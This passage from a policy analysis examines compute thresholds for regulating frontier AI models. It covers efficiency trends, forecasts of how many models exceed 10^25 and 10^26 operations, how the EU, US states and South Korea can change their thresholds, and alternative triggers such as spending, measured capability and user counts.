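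The evidence for slow ageing has large gaps, though. Ho objects that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or post-training, and Ho thinks better data explains most of the recent progress. One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from an earlier one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A separate comparison, which does not extrapolate from small runs, implies an overall gain of two to five times a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3, the company's leading model of 2020, but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge.

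A model's compute figure can be low because its developers started from an existing model, rather than because they trained efficiently. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's counting methods to two new models and puts the larger at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. But its full title describes continual learning of frontier models, so the figure appears to cover only further training on another developer's model. It still supports the developers' conclusion that they owe no systemic-risk duties. If 4.6 × 10^23 is less than a third of the original model's compute, they are not the provider. If it is more than a third, the original took less than 1.4 × 10^24, and the combined total is still far below the threshold.

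A value of *r* between 2 and 10 fits most of this evidence, so a given capability becomes ten times cheaper in about one to three years. Legislators can't expect a fixed threshold to correspond to the same capability for much longer than that.

### How many models are above each line

The largest training runs have grown even faster than *r* = 3. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and training xAI's Grok 3, released 23 months later, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. That increase matches the trend almost exactly.

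Epoch AI's public list, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on that list, and the Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is the largest known run. No newer public list seems to exist, and the Commission has not published its own, so nobody outside the companies and the AI Office knows how many models were above either threshold in December 2026.

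In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that the compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models ever released above each compute threshold, with 90% intervals.

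| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The known models fit Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 reasonably well. Epoch AI had counted 33 models by mid-2025, or 55 including uncertain cases, against a forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. At 10^26, the three known models are at the bottom of the forecast range, either because the forecast was too high or because developers disclosed too little. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within their intervals, but this check is weakened because the method was built from data for the same years.

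Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. The central 2027 projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but this is only mild reassurance because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database.

Spending has kept pace with these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 hours. Much smaller companies can also afford to reach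 the thresholds. If prices have kept halving every two years since Heim and Koessler made their estimates, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs about $3.5 million.

Many models above the EU's line are therefore old or second-rate. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of its 33 models, and 19 of those 25 used less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute. Not all 19 are obsolete, though, since they include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was among the best models of its time and came out in the same month as Grok 3. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer.

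The number of models subject to duties is also smaller than the number above the threshold. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. However, their forecast leaves out companies that modify an existing model enough to become its provider.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

How a compute threshold should change depends on the law's purpose. It should rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to monitor the most advanced models, but if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as it takes less compute to train a model with that ability.

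The EU's text defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model as capable as GPT-4 can be well inside the class one year and outside it three years later without becoming any less dangerous. Executive Order 14110 defined its models by dangerous abilities, regardless of what other models could do. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It is about catastrophic harm, but its yearly review must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

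Before the duties began, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned outside experts to study the problem. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Commission (2025) released the study with five others that October, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

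One proposal gives two reasons to raise a threshold over time. A regulator can assess only so many models, and society may adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI systems to defend against it. The proposal's reason to lower the threshold is improvements in algorithmic efficiency. It recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models above it, recent gains in capability and new evidence on efficiency. Because experiments on efficiency are very expensive, it also raises the possibility that the enforcement authorities could pay for some.

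If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would probably need to raise it again after a year or two. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027.

A higher threshold also does not always capture the leading models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, was below 10^26, and its release would not have required a transparency report under SB 53 had the law been in force. The estimate is imprecise, since Epoch AI's figures based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also expected training compute to rise again with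 GPT-6.

### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for keeping the threshold current and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change it. These two developments usually call for opposite changes. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could supplement the threshold with an official capability test.

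It has to do this through a delegated act, following the steps in Article 97:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts appointed by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
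4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot replace the Commission's number with their own. The Commission's power to adopt such acts lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

A new threshold takes three to six months to become law after the Commission adopts it. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training run would more than double in six months. Preparing a new threshold takes much longer. Bertuzzi reported in the summer of 2025 that the Commission would brief EU governments that September on its plans to update the threshold, but the review was still only a stated priority the following February. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since.

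The Commission can act faster through its guidelines, which need no approval from Parliament or the Council. Orrick expects the guidelines to evolve with the technology. The Commission could use them to change which compute counts, and so which models exceed the threshold, without changing the threshold itself. If it stopped counting private synthetic data, for example, model A's total would fall from 6.6 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25. But courts limit how far it can reinterpret the Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation".

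The US Commerce Department used its power under Executive Order 14110 only to propose a rule in September 2024 that would have kept the 10^26 threshold. The rule never became final.

In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it has said it will consider only comments submitted before 1 June 2026. The legislature then has to pass a bill. Ordinary California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, so a change recommended in this round would probably apply from January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. By then, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen to about a sixth of its June 2026 level if *r* = 3, and the largest training run will be about 13 times bigger if it grows fivefold a year.

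New York's reviews start later than California's. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office that supervises developers must report every year from 1 January 2028, and each report must include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office can discuss the whole law or recommend nothing, while California's department must examine three specific definitions. The office could shift the effective threshold slightly by making rules on how developers count compute, but it could not replace 10^26 with another number without contradicting the statute.

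| Instrument | Who can change the number | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Proposed rule kept 10^26 and never became final |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | None; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 | Legislature rewrote the trigger in March 2026 and kept 10^26 |

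Of the four, only New York has replaced a trigger after enacting it. It did so through ordinary legislation, about three months after the governor signed the original. A legislature can therefore act as fast as the Commission when the main parties agree, but it may not do so for a technical update that nobody is campaigning for.

### What rebuttal and designation cost the regulator

Until the Commission changes the threshold, it can correct individual misclassifications. As the leading models become more capable, more of the models just above 10^25 should be able to leave the class through rebuttal.

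Each of these cases takes staff time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 53 models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2026. If the providers of half of them contested the presumption and each case took one official four months, the roughly 26 cases would take nearly nine person-years of work. That is about a quarter of the annual output of the 36 people in the evaluation unit when enforcement began.

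The actual number of cases will probably be much lower, because contesting does not suspend a provider's duties. Under an outdated threshold, providers that don't contest will have to notify, test and document models that nobody considers advanced, and the AI Office will still have to process the paperwork. Unless the Commission publishes its reasons for accepting a rebuttal, the next company with a similar model will have to start from the beginning.

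Designation takes the Commission more work because it has to find the model and prove its case. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, the protein model trained with 10^24 operations, partly because of the unusual kinds of data it takes in and produces. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, although its own rough test looks for text, speech, images or video. It would then have to weigh the Annex XIII criteria for ESM3, and repeat the process for the next model.

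California and New York avoid all of this work, so a small office can administer each state's law. But an outdated threshold stays wrong for every affected model until the legislature changes it.

If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the Commission would still have casework. Providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer need to rebut the presumption, but the Commission would have to designate any of those models that still matched the leaders. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 would have been one of them when it came out. The burden of proof for such a model would move from its provider to the Commission, and the extra duties would start only once the Commission designated it.

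## Would a different kind of trigger work better?

Before California passed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues sorted the possible triggers into four groups. A trigger can be based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the finished model's test results, or its impact once people use it. They advise choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose, such as company size for a law meant to spare start-ups or the model's capabilities for one meant to prevent misuse.

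They then raise practical questions about when a developer can first measure the quantity, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can confirm it. Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a rule applies may conclude that it does not. New York City let employers decide whether its rules on automated hiring tools applied to them, and few published the required audits.

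### A line that moves with the largest training run

Legislators could replace the fixed threshold with a fraction of the largest known training run. If the fraction were a tenth, Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 operations would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. Model A, at 6.6 × 10^25, would be covered, and model B, the distilled model at 9 × 10^24, would not. If the largest run then grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and model A would no longer be covered, without any official acting.

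A threshold that rises with the largest training run suits a law about the most advanced models, such as the EU's, but not one about dangerous abilities. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r*. After *t* years, a developer just under a fixed threshold can build a model that would take *r*^*t* times today's threshold to build with today's methods. Under the rising threshold, the multiple is (*gr*)^*t*. With *g* = 5 and *r* = 3, the multiple after two years is 9 under the fixed threshold and 225 under the rising one. To keep covering the same abilities, the threshold would have to fall to a third of its level each year.

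Developers would also struggle to know a moving threshold in advance, because it depends on a rival's compute, which is usually secret. A regulator could publish the figure every January, but California and New York don't collect the data. One company's run of 5 × 10^27 operations would also raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 for everyone and exempt almost every other known model. Hooker's proposal, a percentile of the models released each year, doesn't depend on one run, but it depends on which models the regulator counts, and counting many small models would lower the threshold.

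### The developer's spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as total spending on AI research and development. Many risks depend on how a company works, including how it guards its model weights and what it lets unreleased models do, and only loosely on the compute used to train any one model. A spending test would also cover a company that trains many models just below a compute threshold.

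Under such a test, coverage of model A would depend on who made it. Training it would have cost about $46 million at 2024 prices, so a start-up that made nothing else would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, while a large company would meet the threshold through its other spending. Model B's developer would almost certainly be too small to be covered. But if the teacher's developer had made model B, the company would probably be covered already, and nobody would have to work out how much of the teacher's ability model B had kept.

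A trigger based on developer size can miss a small developer that makes a powerful model, as DeepSeek did. Bommasani and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic might look small by head count, while a large company in another industry that is only trying out AI would look like a major developer. Counting only AI spending solves the head-count problem but can still miss small developers with powerful models.

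The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026, puts spending and compute together. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same 10^26 operations and nearly the same sentence on counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending, affiliates included, over the previous 36 months:

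| Tier | Test, in addition to a model above 10^26 | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency and incident reporting |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

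Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Two hypothetical companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show how the federal FRONTIER Act's test differs from the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53. The first had revenue of $20 million a year for three years and spent $3 billion on AI. It is large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. The second has revenue of $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years, so it is large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. If the aim is to identify the companies doing the most advanced work, the federal test classifies both more accurately.

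*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes this as a fix for the "Ilya loophole", through which a rich laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without any legal duties. The phrase presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence raised billions before selling anything. The fix is only partial. A laboratory that spends $3 billion and earns nothing has the basic duties but doesn't count as "large", because the bill requires both the spending and $50 million in revenue for that category.

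Spending is fairly easy to verify because companies keep accounts. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it. It does not list serving customers, so a company that uses the same chips to train models at night and serve customers by day would have to divide the cost of the chips between the two, and would have a reason to assign more of it to serving customers.

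The bill also doesn't go as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. It uses spending to decide which companies it covers, but a company's risk framework has to cover only its frontier models. If the teacher's developer released model B, its framework could leave out that model.

### Testing the finished model

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models or systems that are at most a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks. They quote the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum accepts tests of high-risk abilities as well as benchmarks.

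A definition like this removes old models automatically. A model that matches the leaders at release leaves the class about a year later, and one that starts six months behind leaves after about six months. The regulator doesn't have to hear a rebuttal or estimate training efficiency.

It is hard to predict whether model A would qualify in December 2026. At *r* = 3, its 6.6 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to about 2 × 10^26 a year earlier, which is less than half of Grok 4's compute. At *r* = 10, they are equivalent to 6.6 × 10^26, which is more than Grok 4's compute. Its developer would have to train and test the model to find out. Model B is probably too far behind its teacher to pass a general test, but it might qualify under the Forum's definition if it had kept the teacher's hacking skills.

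Brundage and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this trigger. If the leading scores stall, last year's best score is close to this year's and few models qualify, but many qualify after a year of rapid progress. A model trained on specialised data can also be dangerous in one field and score badly on general tests. They concede that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and think this helps explain why regulators prefer them.

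Other fields regulate by test result. Bommasani and colleagues point out that US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure. A toy's lead content doesn't depend on how hard the tester tries, but a developer can understate its model's capabilities by testing it half-heartedly. A capability trigger would give every developer near the threshold a reason to do that, while the EU's presumption gives one only to the few providers that contest it. Bommasani and colleagues call capability triggers promising but doubt that enough trustworthy evaluations exist yet. They suggest that government testing bodies and companies' own safety frameworks could lead to agreed measures.

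### Counting users

A trigger based on market reach fits harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring decisions spread over thousands of employers. It wouldn't become obsolete as training gets cheaper, and it would apply the same test to models A and B, since either could have 50 million users or none.

A trigger based on reach would be nearly useless against theft or misuse by one skilled attacker. A laboratory's most capable model has no reach while only its own staff use it. The developer of an open model may not know how many people run it, so a regulator would need some other way to monitor the market. Bommasani and colleagues also note that the kind of use matters as well as the amount, and a user count doesn't measure the kind of use. The EU's presumption at 10,000 business users applies to only one of the Annex XIII criteria, and a user count probably shouldn't decide more than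 that.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that uses several tests has to say whether a model must meet all of them or any one. Requiring all of them reduces over-inclusion but makes evasion easier, since a developer can avoid coverage by failing a single test. Accepting any one reduces under-inclusion and evasion but covers more harmless models. It also makes it harder for a developer to be sure it is not covered, because it has to rule out every test, whereas clearly failing one is enough when all are required.

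Under the decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the safety duties apply only to AI systems that meet three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, the system uses the most advanced technology, and it could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Models A and B both don't meet the compute condition. A developer whose system does meet it can still dispute the other two, so the Korean trigger works more like the EU's presumption than California's fixed threshold. But Korea has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models below the threshold, so the duties don't cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

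Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would trigger regulation, with one for general ability and others for particular dangers. A biology threshold could cover a protein model that every general test would miss. Brundage and colleagues also consider letting expert officials grant quick exemptions. The EU's rebuttal procedure is a slower version of this.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main way around it | What makes it go out of date | Models A and B |
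|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | Before training, if a regulator publishes the line | Efficient training or distillation | More efficient training | A covered for now; B not |
| AI spending | Before training | Building cheaply; assigning costs to customer service | Inflation and cheaper chips | Depends on who made them |
| Measured ability | After training | Weak testing | Saturated benchmarks | A uncertain; B probably not, except on a narrow test |
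| Market reach | After release | Internal use; disputed user counts | A growing market | Depends on users |
| Compute and other conditions (South Korea) | Before training if below 10^26; otherwise uncertain | Failing any one condition | More efficient training | Neither covered |

### Who may move the line

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a way to get both stability and detail, in which the legislature writes a general definition and an agency writes a more technical one that it can update.

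The FRONTIER Act adopts half of this, because its thresholds could be raised but not lowered without a new law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could at most leave it unchanged. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as those above the threshold, Congress would have to act to cover it.

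An earlier federal bill gave the executive even less power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, according to LegiScan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. They compare it with two proposals from the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators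 inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

These duties make a bad trigger more harmful. Under SB 53, a company with a mediocre model above the threshold has to publish some documents, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for permission to sell the model. The SAFE AI draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies limit the growth of their models' abilities or of the "inputs" to development. Compute is the most obvious input, so the government could end up capping the quantity that now only determines who is regulated.

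### The case for a plain compute number

Heim and Koessler point out that test results and user counts come too late to trigger duties that apply during training. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to hold a developer to rules on training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules applied.

Better tests and more evaluators would not solve this. Even under the SAFE AI draft, the government would need to know which companies to send its evaluators to, and it can't find out by testing models it has never heard of. It first needs some early, easily obtained measure. This is why Bommasani and colleagues, who think compute should not be used alone, still see it as possibly the most attractive of the cost measures and would use it as a first screen. Brundage and colleagues warn against a threshold based on pre-training alone. The current laws already count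 reinforcement learning as well, but they could hardly count the computation behind each answer, because a developer can't know before training how much its customers will use.

This defence works against capability and reach as triggers, but much less well against spending, which a company also knows in advance. Compute still has an advantage with newcomers. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion, spends $400 million in its first year and begins a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory is far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test and may stay there until the model is finished. The 10^26 line covers it on the first day of training, and the bill keeps that line as the only test for its lowest tier.
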